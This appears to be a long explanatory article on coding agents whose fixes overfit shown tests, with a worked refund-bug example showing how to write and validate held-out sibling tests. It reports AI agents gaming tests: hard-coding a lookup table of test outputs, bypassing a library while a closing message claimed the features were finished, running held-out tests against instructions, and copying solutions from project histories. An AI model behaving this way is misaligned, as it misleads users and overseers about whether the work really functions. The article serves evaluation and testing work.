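One pair comes from pytest, a testing tool for Python. A contributor changed how pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's own copy of Python and its packages. The new code looked for a standard marker file. Environments made with the package manager conda didn't contain that file, so pytest began collecting test files from installed packages. The change had passed review, and the problem surfaced 23 days after it was merged.

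Across eleven models, agents completed the original task 60.7% of the time on average, but they both completed it and avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, at 24.5%, and completed the original task 77.8% of the time. Of its solutions to the 165 tasks it completed, 113 failed the tests from the later repair, an overfitting rate of 68%.

All eleven models failed a task to reorder some steps in a Python library that builds classes from declared fields. One step calls a user-supplied function, which often returns a generator, a Python object whose items can be read only once. In the new order, the library reads the items twice and finds nothing the second time. The developers eventually fixed this with a single line that stores the items before anything reads them. An equally short sibling test would repeat an existing test with a function that returns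 a generator instead of a list.

The models could write such repairs when they knew what to repair. When Patel and colleagues described the later defect to five of them, those models fixed it 91% of the time on average. The hard part was noticing the condition. Asking for more care helped somewhat, but it also lowered scores on the original task. A prompt to think about unstated edge cases raised GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score from 18.4% to 31.6% and reduced its score on the original task by about two points. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed its own finished patch, it caught some missed conditions but broke some correct code. Its combined score rose from 24.5% to 35.8%, while its score on the original task fell from 77.8% to 68.4%.

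Patel and colleagues included a task only if the developers' own first change failed the later tests, so Claude Opus 5's 68% failure rate should not be read as the chance that an ordinary fix by the model is faulty. By the same measure, the human failure rate is 100%. Only 112 of the 212 tasks are bug fixes, while 88 add features and 12 do both. The agents never saw a test, so their failures show that they overlooked something, not that they wrote code to fit visible tests.

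### Wrong fixes that pass the hidden tests

Some wrong fixes pass even tests that the agent never saw. To estimate how many, Applis, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Software Engineering agent as AI Software Engineer*, read a sample of 218 results that had met the benchmarks' criteria for success and compared each with the reference solution. The results came from USEagent, an agent they built to repair bugs, write code and write tests, which they ran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

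They judged 23 of the 218 (10.5%) to be overfitted. On the repair tasks, which came from SWE-bench Verified, the rate was 13.6%. Those fixes had already passed the developers' hidden tests, so the 13.6% includes only overfitting that those tests missed. It shouldn't be compared with a rate for fixes that had only stopped a crash.

In most of the overfitted results, the patch added a condition that returned early with a fixed value. But an early return is sometimes the right way to handle an unusual input, and Applis and colleagues decided such cases by how far the patch was from the developers' fix. That standard is weak because, as the Java charting patch showed, a correct fix can look nothing like the developers' version. They set aside another 33 results as functionally correct but too odd for a maintainer to accept, such as a patch that added a new vector library to a project that is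 itself a vector library. Counting those as failures too would raise the rate from 10.5% to about 26%.

Applis and colleagues compare USEagent's overfitting rate of 10.5% with the 31% that earlier work reported for AutoCodeRover, the agent they built USEagent from. They credit part of the improvement to USEagent's ability to run more of a project's tests while it works, which is plausible. But the 10.5% also includes test-writing tasks, where they found little overfitting. The 13.6% rate for repair tasks alone is a fairer comparison, though it and the AutoCodeRover rate still come from separate audits of different agents.

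### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The table gives the share of fixes that passed a first check and then failed a stricter one. It omits Smith and colleagues' result because they reported the share of tests passed, and the 41% from *P2Patch* because that is a share of runs.

| Fixes counted | What the agent had | What judged the fixes | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 security fixes, Claude Opus 4.7 | bug description | maintainers' tests | 33% |
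| 59 Go security fixes, Claude Sonnet 4.0 | bug description and proof of concept | maintainers' tests | about 50% |
| 207 security fixes, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | crash report and crashing input | related crashing inputs | 16% |
| the same 207 fixes | the same | related crashing inputs, harmless inputs and unit tests | 39% |
| 165 completed changes, Claude Opus 5 | task description | tests from a later repair | 68% |
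| 218 successful results, USEagent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | task description | people comparing with the reference | 10.5% |

An average of the last column would not represent any particular agent or kind of bug. Comparisons within several of these studies also show how much a single choice can change the rate.

Readers can easily overlook whether a failure rate covers only the fixes that passed the shown check or all the bugs. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, a news report on the Northwestern study, correctly gives both rates for Claude Opus 4.7. A third of the model's crash-stopping patches failed the maintainers' tests (33 of 101), and it failed them on roughly four in ten bugs (44 of 112, including 11 where the crash continued). Someone deciding whether to trust a fix that has passed its check needs the first rate, though a potential buyer of the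 tool may care more about the second.

The overfitting rate can also depend on what information the agent is given. Showing Claude Sonnet 4.0 the proof of concept for the Go bugs raised the rate from about 40% to about 50%. But when Le and colleagues told the same model how to build and test the C and C++ projects, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%, while the share of those fixes that failed the maintainers' tests stayed at about 61%.

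The failure rate depends on the model, even when everything else stays the same. On PatchBench, Shen and colleagues ran the agent program OpenHands with GPT-5 and with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models stopped the original crash in at least 96% of tasks, but 56% of GPT-5's crash-stopping fixes failed a later check, compared with 41% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model Applis and colleagues used, is therefore a poor guide to a current model.

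The strictness of the held-out tests has the largest effect. The third and fourth rows of the table describe the same fixes, but the failure rate is 16% when they are tested only on related crashing inputs and 39% when harmless inputs and unit tests are added. Stricter tests aren't always better, because some reject correct fixes. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of their maintainers' tests may be too narrow, and a few of the 33 failures could be good fixes.

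Finally, each group of researchers picked its bugs for a purpose. Le and colleagues needed bugs for which the maintainers had written new tests, which favours well-maintained projects. Shen and colleagues wanted bugs whose cause lies far from the crash, and Patel and colleagues wanted defects that a human had missed. None of the groups drew a random sample of the bugs that developers hand to agents. A team that wants to know its own rate will have to run held-out tests on a sample of its agent's passing fixes.

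## Choosing and validating a held-out sibling test

For most bugs nobody has written a held-out test, so a team that wants to check its agent's fixes has to write its own. The work goes in this order:

1. State the requirement in one sentence.
2. List the conditions the sentence covers: kinds of input, boundaries, callers, earlier states and errors.
3. Pick one condition for the shown test, usually the one in the bug report.
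4. Write siblings that each change one condition of the shown test.
5. Make at least one sibling a guarding test, which checks behaviour that is already right and must stay right.
6. Run every sibling on the original code and on the reference fix.
7. Run them again on a fix that is wrong on purpose, and on a correct fix written differently from the reference.
8. Store the siblings where the agent can't reach them, and run them once, after it has finished.

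The siblings should be ready before anyone reads the agent's fix, because a tester who has seen the fix may think only of the cases it handles.

### From a bug report to three tests

Take an invented example. The accounts department of an online shop reports that a customer who had paid $50 for an order got $30 back, asked for another $30, and got that too. This is the code:

```
def refund(order, amount):
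    if amount > order.paid:
        raise RefundRefused("Refund exceeds payment")
    order.refunds.append(amount)
```

Here `order.paid` is the amount the customer paid, and `order.refunds` lists the refunds so far. The function either adds a refund request to that list or refuses it by raising a `RefundRefused` error. It compares each request with the payment but doesn't account for earlier refunds.

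The requirement could be "The refunds on an order must never add up to more than the customer paid." The bug report alone doesn't settle this, because it could also mean only that the shop accidentally paid one $30 refund twice. Someone who knows the shop has to decide which is meant. The agent should then get the written requirement along with the bug report, or the sibling tests will check for something it was never told.

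The conditions are:

- **Input and boundary:** the request can be below, exactly at, or above the amount still refundable.
- **State:** the order can have no earlier refunds, one, or several.
- **Callers:** the customer-service page and a nightly job for returned parcels both call `refund`, and a search of the code may turn up more.
- **Errors:** the request can be zero or negative, or the bank may have rejected an earlier refund.

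The sentence leaves open whether a refund the bank rejected counts towards the limit. The tester can ask the accounts department or leave that condition out of the test. Guessing is worse, because a test based on a wrong guess will reject correct fixes.

The case in the report becomes the shown test, and two other conditions become siblings:

| Test | Paid | Earlier refunds | Request | Required result |
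|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | $50 | $30 | $30 | refuse |
| Split history | $50 | $20 and $10 | $30 | refuse |
| Exact limit | $50 | $30 | $20 | pay |

Each sibling differs from the shown test in one respect, so a failure points to a cause. The split-history test keeps the same request and earlier total but splits that total across two refunds. The exact-limit test changes only the request. It is the guarding test, because the faulty code already pays this refund and the fixed code should still pay it.

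Testing with two items instead of one is an easy change that testers often miss. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write whole test suites from detailed descriptions of 165 programs, then ran the suites on versions of each program with one requirement deliberately broken. One description required a search command to accept several files. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file, so its suite missed a version that ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault by testing with two files.

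Written for pytest, the split-history test looks like this:

```
def test_counts_every_earlier_refund():
    order = Order(paid=50, refunds=[20, 10])
    with pytest.raises(RefundRefused):
        refund(order, 30)
    assert order.refunds == [20, 10]
```

The last line checks that the refused request did not end up in the list anyway. The test creates the order with its earlier refunds already in place, as the shop would when loading an order from its database. Creating them by calling `refund` twice would be riskier, because a wrong fix might refuse one of those calls and stop the test before it reached the request it is meant to check.

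### Running the tests on known versions

A sibling test aimed at the fault must fail on the original code and pass on the reference fix, which in the example changes the condition to `sum(order.refunds) + amount > order.paid`. A guarding test must pass on both versions.

Patel and colleagues applied the same rule when they built their benchmark. Only 815 of 2,262 candidate pairs of changes passed this stage, which also required the tests to run and produce readable results.

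A test's failure on the original code only counts if the bug causes it. A test can also fail there because a package is missing. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026), a study of whether language models delete code when they should, describes discarding any test that stops with an error, is skipped, is never picked up by the test runner, or gives the same result on both versions of the code. Some tests also give different results on identical code, perhaps because they depend on timing. Egashira and colleagues ran each suite three times on the correct program and dropped every test whose result varied.

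The reference fix should go through the same steps as the agent's fix, since a fault in the set-up can make a correct fix fail. *Decided or Open?* (2026) describes a way to measure how often this happens, using old results. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, apart from comments and spacing. Such a copy should pass if the whole fix lies inside the one routine that the model rewrote, so the share of these copies recorded as failing shows how often the set-up rejects correct fixes.

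A test can be unfair even if it fails before the reference fix and passes after it. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, some added tests read the source file and check that a particular piece of code is gone. These tests suit a study of deletion, but as a general check they would reject a fix that kept the code and corrected the behaviour another way.

### Trying a wrong fix and another right one

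Running the test on a different correct fix exposes this kind of unfairness. Suppose the shop's reference fix also changed the error message to "Only $20 left to refund", and the first draft of the split-history test checked for those words. The draft fails on the original code and passes on the reference fix, as it should. But a developer could work out the remaining balance, refuse the request, and keep the old message. The draft would reject that fix over wording nobody asked for, so the message check has to be removed.

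*Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a real case in which a program's help text left out one of its options. A reviewing model added the option to the text that the `usage()` function prints, and the help then listed it. The fix still scored zero because the test required `usage()` to return the text instead of printing it.

Tests can also become too loose. If the split-history test accepted any error instead of only `RefundRefused`, it would pass a fix that left out `sum` and tried to add a number to a list. Python raises an error at that line, so this fix would crash on every refund. The exact-limit test would catch the crash, but a tester who had written only the split-history test would miss it.

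A deliberately wrong fix shows whether a test can detect faults other than the original one. One wrong fix for the shop counts only the latest refund. In the split-history test, it adds $10 to the $30 request, gets $40, and wrongly pays. Another refuses any request that brings the total to $50 or more, so it wrongly turns down the last $20 in the exact-limit test. Both wrong fixes pass the shown test, but each fails one of the sibling tests.

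Running tests only on correct code would not reveal such weaknesses. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, 96% of Claude Opus 5's tests passed on the correct program, yet its suites caught only 55.5% of the faulty versions, the best result of the six models. Many of the misses came from input combinations that no test tried, but some came from weak assertions. For example, one test had a program generate a setup script for the Elvish command-line shell, then checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands. A faulty version that returned a script for a different shell passed.

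The wrong fix should break the rule in general, not only for the values used in the test. When Egashira and colleagues left out an instruction to do this, a model wrote a faulty version that failed only for the domain names `site1.test`, `site2.test` and `site3.test`. With the instruction, it wrote one that dropped all but the first of three domains, whatever their names. Catching a version that fails only on the test's own values is little evidence that the test would catch a realistic mistake.

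### When there is no reference fix

Everyday bugs rarely come with a reference fix, because the agent's fix is supposed to be the first one. The test's expected value therefore has to come from the written requirement. The customer paid $50 and has already been refunded $30, so the shop should approve a further refund of $20 but refuse one of $30.

A second person should work out the expected values from the requirement before seeing the tester's answers. If their answers differ, the requirement probably needs rewriting before anyone writes more tests. Neither person should take an expected value from the agent's fix, because the test would then pass even if the fix were wrong.

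Without a reference fix, the tester can still run the sibling test on the original code. To replace the run on the reference fix, the tester can write a small correct version of the code and keep it from the agent. For `refund`, this means changing one line. For a harder bug, it may not be practical. Without that check, a sibling test that fails on the agent's fix could itself be wrong, so someone has to compare both the test and the fix with the requirement before deciding that the fix is wrong.

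### Two fixes that pass the shown test

Now suppose that two agents work on the refund bug. The first produces this condition, which refuses any amount that already appears in the list of refunds:

```
if amount in order.refunds or amount > order.paid:
```

The second agent's fix refuses every refund after the first:

```
if order.refunds or amount > order.paid:
```

Both fixes pass the shown test. The table shows what every version of the code does in all three tests.

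| Version of the code | Shown | Split history | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required result | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Original code | pay (wrong) | pay (wrong) | pay |
| Reference fix | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Alternative correct fix | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Wrong on purpose: counts only the latest refund | refuse | pay (wrong) | pay |
| Wrong on purpose: refuses at exactly $50 | refuse | refuse | refuse (wrong) |
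| First agent: refuses a repeated amount | refuse | pay (wrong) | pay |
| Second agent: allows one refund per order | refuse | refuse | refuse (wrong) |

The first agent's fix is incomplete. It prevents the same refund from being paid twice, but a customer can still get too much back by asking for a different amount. The second agent's fix causes a regression, because a customer who has returned one item can no longer get a refund for another. The accounts department might never notice, since the shop loses no money. If the project's older tests try only one refund per order, both fixes would pass them.

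Three tests can still miss mistakes. A fix that compared refunds with the pre-discount price, say $55, would pass all three. A request for $21 after a $30 refund on a discounted order would expose the error.

### What an audit of 731 tasks found

Professional benchmark builders also write bad held-out tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. In one review of the flagged tasks, investigator agents examined each task several times before a researcher made the final judgement, labelling 200 tasks (27.4%) broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 (34.1%) were identified as broken.

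OpenAI sorted most of the problems into four categories, which apply equally well to a test for the refund bug:

- **Too strict:** the test enforces implementation details that the task doesn't state, such as the exact words of an error message.
- **Too vague:** the task leaves out a requirement that the test enforces and that nobody could reasonably infer, such as how to treat a refund the bank rejected.
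- **Too shallow:** the test checks too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The shown test would have this fault if it were the only check.
- **Misleading:** the task points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from a project called OpenLibrary, where the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

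A tester can fix a strict or shallow test by changing the test, but fixing a vague or misleading task means changing the written requirement.

Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they could not find problems the filter had missed. Shallow tests seem especially easy to overlook. The engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review.

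OpenAI attributes much of the strictness to the tests' origin in pull requests, where developers write tests to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, after finding similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, and has now withdrawn that recommendation.

### Would every correct fix pass?

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, offer a question for finding strict tests. If several competent developers who know the project and have read the task, but haven't seen the tests or the reference fix, each wrote a correct fix, would all of those fixes pass?

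Each test gets a score based on how far it goes beyond the task description. A test scores 1 if it checks what the task describes almost word for word, and 2 if it adds only what a careful reader would infer. It scores 3 if it requires one of several valid choices, such as a particular order or message. It scores 4 if it checks how the developer wrote the fix, for example by calling a private routine or requiring a name the task never mentions.

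In one of their examples, a Django form element for choosing a date crashed when it received a very large year. The bug report's only requirement was that it not crash, but the test requires the exact text `0-0-0`. A developer could reasonably make the element return the submitted values instead, as it already does with other invalid dates, and that fix would fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu had two language models score tasks and flagged a task only when both gave it 3 or 4. On tasks with known answers, the method caught 89% of the over-specified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks. The Pro figure is less certain because it exceeds OpenAI's estimate for all kinds of fault combined, and because Aggarwal and Hu could measure wrong flags only on Verified.

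They then had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, though some may be wrong, because looser tests also let wrong fixes through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. So after loosening a test, the tester should run the deliberately wrong fixes again.

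Stricter tests can reject correct fixes that behave differently from the reference fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, describes SWE-ABS, a project that added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified. The project's researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference fix. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

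### A checklist for unfair tests

Patel and colleagues had a language model check whether the held-out tests in each of their tasks were fair. The model gave a task the code A if it found no problem, and otherwise the first code that applied from this list:

| Code | Problem | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Coupled tests | Tests cover unrelated parts of the program, where a correct fix could fail for other reasons |
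| B2 | Unstated names | Tests require names, messages or values that appear only in the reference fix |
| B3 | Outside information | Essential facts sit behind a link that nobody quoted |
| B4 | Ambiguous requirement | The expected behaviour, the steps to reproduce the fault or the conditions for acceptance are missing |
| B5 | Bundled changes | Tests depend on unrelated changes in the reference fix |
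| B6 | Unstated approach | Tests require a method or internal detail that neither the report nor the code suggests |
| B7 | Inline test | A test sits among the source changes instead of the test changes |
| B8 | Visual requirement | The task depends on a picture |
| B9 | Other language | Part of the problem description is not in English |
| B10 | Text-file tests | The test changes only edit plain-text data files |
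| B11 | Several problems | The fix repairs independent faults, and it is unclear which ones the tests cover |

The codes follow *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which describes a large automatic collection of repair tasks. In that collection, correct fixes failed because of unrelated regressions (B1) and because tests expected names the description didn't give (B2). For a team writing its own sibling tests, B1 to B6 and B11 matter most. The other codes mainly help when a program collects old changes in bulk. However, B7 can also affect a team that withholds only the test files, because the agent can then see inline tests by mistake.

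Patel and colleagues' model also excluded cases where maintainers later reversed a deliberate choice for policy reasons, such as complaints that a change was too disruptive. No agent could have predicted such a reversal from the code. But if the original choice had an objective defect, such as rejecting valid input, the model kept the case.

The list has no code for a shallow test. Its codes cover tests that require too much or the wrong thing, so a test could get an A and still pass almost any fix. The run on deliberately wrong fixes has to catch shallow tests.

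A test with a bad code can sometimes be repaired. In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) kept candidate tasks with codes B2 and B5 because they thought they could repair them by rewriting tests or clarifying descriptions. After each change to a test, they ran it on fixes saved from earlier attempts. When they clarified a description, they had agents attempt the task again, since a fix written for the old wording would not fairly test the new one. A small team can check its own test changes in the same way if it keeps its wrong fixes and its alternative correct fix with the test.

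### Keeping the test and its output out of reach

A good sibling test is no longer held out once the agent can find it, read its output or look up the accepted fix. Le and colleagues had to block several of these leaks in their security study, and other benchmarks have had similar problems. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June after finding that some models had copied solutions from projects' histories.

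The same can happen when a team tries an agent on bugs it has already fixed. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes how it runs the benchmark, which includes deleting all history after the original report and blocking network access.

The tests should run on a clean copy of the project, as they do in SWE-bench. Dobrovolskii and colleagues also discard any changes the agent made to test files, so it can't pass by editing a test.

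A held-out test's output needs the same protection as the test itself. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that has agents rebuild an existing website from a specification, and gives them visible tests and a folder of held-out tests. The agents were supposed to run the held-out tests once, at the end, but nothing stopped them from running those tests earlier or more often.

In one batch, nine attempts to rebuild a small site ran properly. Seven of the agents ran the held-out tests at least five times, and all seven passed. The other two ran the tests once, as instructed, and failed because their pages contained placeholder text. The test required wording for the held-out page that the specification didn't include. When the test failed, its error message printed the full expected text, so an agent could copy that text into the page and pass without opening the test file.

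The sample is small, and Fawcett built the site for the study. But he ran the test on a wrong page himself and saw the answer in the output, so the correlation isn't the only evidence of the leak. The test was also unfair in the sense of code B2, because agents that obeyed the instruction had no way to know the wording. This favoured agents that disobeyed.

Fawcett added the missing text to the specification and repeated the batch. All eight valid attempts passed. According to a later correction to the report, however, the agents still had access to the tests and ran them two to five times. The new results are therefore weak evidence that the agents could have passed without feedback from the tests.

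It is safer to run the siblings on a machine the agent can't access and send the output only to a person. If that person pastes a failure message into the agent's next prompt, the sibling becomes a shown test. Even a score alone reveals something, as it did for the students in Smith and colleagues' study. The next attempt then needs a new held-out sibling. For the refund bug, an agent told about the $20 and $10 refunds might add up only the last two refunds. An order with three earlier refunds of $10 each and a new request for $30 would catch that.

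## What the agent should see of the tests

Feedback can turn a held-out test into a shown one, so the tester should decide before the work starts what the agent may learn from each test. The agent can read the test, learn only whether its code passes, or learn nothing. For the refund bug, an agent that reads the shown test learns which request the shop must refuse. If it learns only that the test fails, it knows something is still wrong but not what. If it learns nothing, it has to work from the accounts department's complaint and the written requirement.

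### The case for showing tests

A test can settle questions that a bug report leaves open. In django-12308, Gagaro's report didn't specify how the page should display a value with no JSON form, but one line of the developers' test did. An agent that had read that line would probably not have chosen the placeholder.

In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) measured how much seeing the tests helped five small language models solve 148 difficult Python exercises. The models had to write new code, not repair a bug. Without tests, they solved 16% to 24% of the exercises on the first attempt, depending on the model. With about half of the tests in the prompt, they solved 29% to 43%, and with all of them, 37% to 55%.

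Some of that gain may be overfitting, because the same tests that appeared in the prompt were used to grade the answers. A solution that fitted only those tests would have counted as a success. When the models saw only half of the tests, the other half was effectively held out, but the published success rates combine the two halves.

In another version of the experiment, Ben Sghaier and colleagues showed the models the tests and told them not to use them. The success rates barely changed, and one model, Phi-4, did slightly better with the prohibition (57%) than without it (55%). A test that the agent can read counts as a shown test, even if the agent is told not to use it.

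Withholding every test is also a problem, because agents write their own tests and stop when those pass. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, when an agent's own final test passed, its code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour in only 52.7% of stages. The figure was 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. An agent's own test can check the right behaviour but expect the wrong result, so an agent shown no tests may fit its code to a worse test of its own.

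### Revising a fix until a generated test passes

Ahmed and colleagues, whose experiments are the source of the django-12308 patch, compared several levels of access to tests on 449 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. For each report, a system called Agentless wrote a fix, and another called e-Otter++ wrote a test from the report and the old code. Ahmed and colleagues ran everything once with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and once with GPT-4o. Newer models have long superseded both, so the failure rates are poor estimates for a current agent, but the comparisons between conditions are more useful.

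Claude's first fix passed the generated test for 229 issues, and 50 of those fixes (21.8%) failed the benchmark's real grading. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. Nobody had yet revised these fixes to suit the generated tests, so the percentages measure how often a fix that passes such a test is wrong even when it wasn't tailored to the test.

Ahmed and colleagues then ran a revision loop of up to 15 rounds on the 220 issues where Claude's fix had failed the generated test. In each round, the model used the results to decide whether the code or the test was at fault, then rewrote the faulty one. Letting it rewrite the test is defensible, because a generated test can be wrong. After the loop, 22 fixes passed, but in three of those cases the model had changed only the test.

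Of Claude's 22 fixes, 14 failed the real grading, as did 13 of GPT-4o's 22. Eight of Claude's fixes passed, but the loop's net gain was five correct fixes from 220 issues. One of the eight issues already had a correct fix before the loop started, and on two other issues the loop turned a correct fix into a wrong one.

The failure rate was 64% with the test shown, up from 22%, but showing the test may not have caused the increase. The loop received only the issues on which the first attempt had failed, and those are likely to be harder. A fair comparison would run the same issues with the test hidden.

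A possible sign of overfitting that testers can look for is a generated test that skips some of the changed lines. In patches that passed both the generated test and the developers' tests, the generated test ran a median of 100% of the changed lines. In overfitted patches, the median was below 80%. Passing the shown test is no evidence that the lines it never ran are correct.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a more recent study, found agents fitting their code to visible tests on a larger scale. An automated reviewer labelled a Qwen model's behaviour during training on repair tasks and found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of attempts. Those attempts resolved 51.6% of their tasks, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. This gap doesn't prove that overfitting lowered the score, since the model may overfit more often on hard tasks.

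### Revealing only pass or fail

Hiding the text of the test looks like a good compromise, because the agent can't write code for values it hasn't seen. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with the same revision loop. The loop normally gave the model the test and extra information, such as the line that seemed to be at fault. They first removed the test, then the extra information, leaving the model with little more than the fact that the test had not yet passed. The table shows how many of the fixes that passed the generated test then failed the real grading.

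| What the model saw while revising | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Test and extra information | 14 of 22 (64%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Extra information only | 13 of 18 (72%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Neither | 8 of 14 (57%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The numbers are too small for any of the differences between the rows to mean much. Correct fixes were fewer when the test was hidden, falling from eight to five or six for Claude and from nine to five for GPT-4o. The loop ran until the generated test passed, and a wrong fix can pass a test that checks too little, whether or not the model has read the test.

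Giving the models a better test had more effect. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues put the developers' own tests into the loop. Some fixes passed these tests but still failed the project's older ones, meaning that they broke something that used to work. This happened with 13 of the 223 passing fixes from Claude (5.8%) and 22 of the 194 from GPT-4o (11.3%).

These rates can't be compared with the 21.8% and 33.0%. The model had already seen the developers' tests, so only the older tests were left to check its fixes, and those don't cover the new behaviour. A fix with special cases for the developers' exact values would have counted as correct. The experiment shows that showing the model a good test doesn't prevent regressions, but it doesn't show how many of the fixes would have passed a new sibling test.

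*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested pass-or-fail feedback on current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Ten agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before, and hidden tests ran after every request. A chain counted as complete if the final program passed all of its hidden tests. Agents that got no test results completed 51% of chains on average. They completed 59% when, after a failed request, they got a message saying only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code.

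The gain varied from 1 to 22 percentage points between models. Agents that were told only that verification had failed repaired between a tenth and a third of their failed requests. When the message also named the failing test, they repaired between a quarter and a half. But the bare message also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point. This is unsurprising, because each repair can damage working code.

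So current agents can make some use of a bare "fail". However, the same hidden tests produced the feedback and judged the repairs. Cuadron and Gupta therefore show that feedback helps agents pass those tests, but not whether the repairs also work in cases the tests don't cover.

The number of times an agent can see its test results also matters. An appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that tried to speed up small graphics-processor programs and received a score after every step. The score covered the small program alone, while a hidden evaluation ran it as part of a larger job. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a better visible score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real improvement. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. These agents were improving speed, not fixing bugs, but each extra result gave them another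 chance to find a change that improved only the score.

### Near-perfect scores and an unused library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) show how far pass-or-fail feedback can lead an agent away from the request. They asked agents to rebuild the web table component from Microsoft's Fluent UI in a different programming framework, as a library that other developers could use in their own applications. The original table served as the specification, so there was little doubt about how the new one should behave.

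The researchers had 222 browser tests that clicked, dragged and typed, then checked how the table responded. A browser can't open a library by itself, so the tests ran on a demo page that used the library. They did 18 runs, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, it could run them any number of times but saw only each test's name and whether the test passed.

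Agents without access to the tests delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. One agent with access never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. The other eleven runs with access ended with 221 or 222 passes.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo pages used the library for selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. In seven of the twelve runs with access, at least one of these functions worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demo page. The library's version was either missing or never used. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, while the agent's closing message described sorting, selection and resizing as finished.

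To confirm this, they disabled the resizing code in two of the delivered libraries. In a GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo page did the resizing itself. In a Claude run whose demo used the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

One GPT-5.5 agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". It did not need to see the test code to do this, because it could tell from the test names and results which behaviours counted. Where it put the code had no effect on the results.

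The same feedback also produced the best work in the study. In four of its six runs with access to the tests, Claude passed all 222 with a library that the demo page actually used, which no agent managed without the tests. Three of those four runs included an instruction to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". When the researchers removed that sentence and some other guidance, Claude bypassed part of the library in two of three runs. GPT-5.5 bypassed it in every run that used the tests, with or without the sentence. Three runs per condition are thin evidence for relying on such an instruction.

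The tests were largely at fault, since they reached the library only through a page that the agent had written itself. This suggests testing with a page written by someone else that uses the delivered library in the normal way, which would in effect be a sibling test with a different caller. Such a page would have failed at once wherever the library was missing.

An agent could make a smaller version of the same mistake with the refund bug. If the test it is shown goes through the customer-service page, the agent can add the missing check to that page's code and leave `refund` unchanged. The test then passes, but the nightly job for returned parcels still overpays.

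### Measuring the gap on larger programs

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure how much shown tests overstate the quality of an agent's work. Each of its 30 tasks asks for a complete program. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. An average task has 59 shown tests and 93 held-out ones.

The shown tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the shown tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The written specification already requires the features to work together. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

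gap = pass rate on the shown tests − pass rate on the held-out tests.

One agent's database passed 100% of the tests the agent could see and 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

The gap compares shares of tests, while an overfitting rate is a share of fixes, so the two aren't interchangeable. The gap should also appear with the held-out pass rate, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

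The results for the C compiler task, which asks for a program that translates C code into machine instructions, show why both numbers matter. One agent, Codex, worked inside a search program that generated many versions and kept the one with the best score on the shown tests. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the shown tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search replaced it with a 2,900-line lookup table, which Codex had made by running the shown test programs through an existing compiler and storing their outputs. This version matched each shown test program to its stored output and printed it, passing 97% of the shown tests and none of the held-out ones.

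Such deliberate tricks were rare. Far more often, features worked alone but not together, or the program mishandled unusual cases. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but much of it could simply be due to the held-out tests being harder than the shown ones. Their agents always had some tests, so the experiments can't separate the effect of seeing tests from the effect of a hard task.

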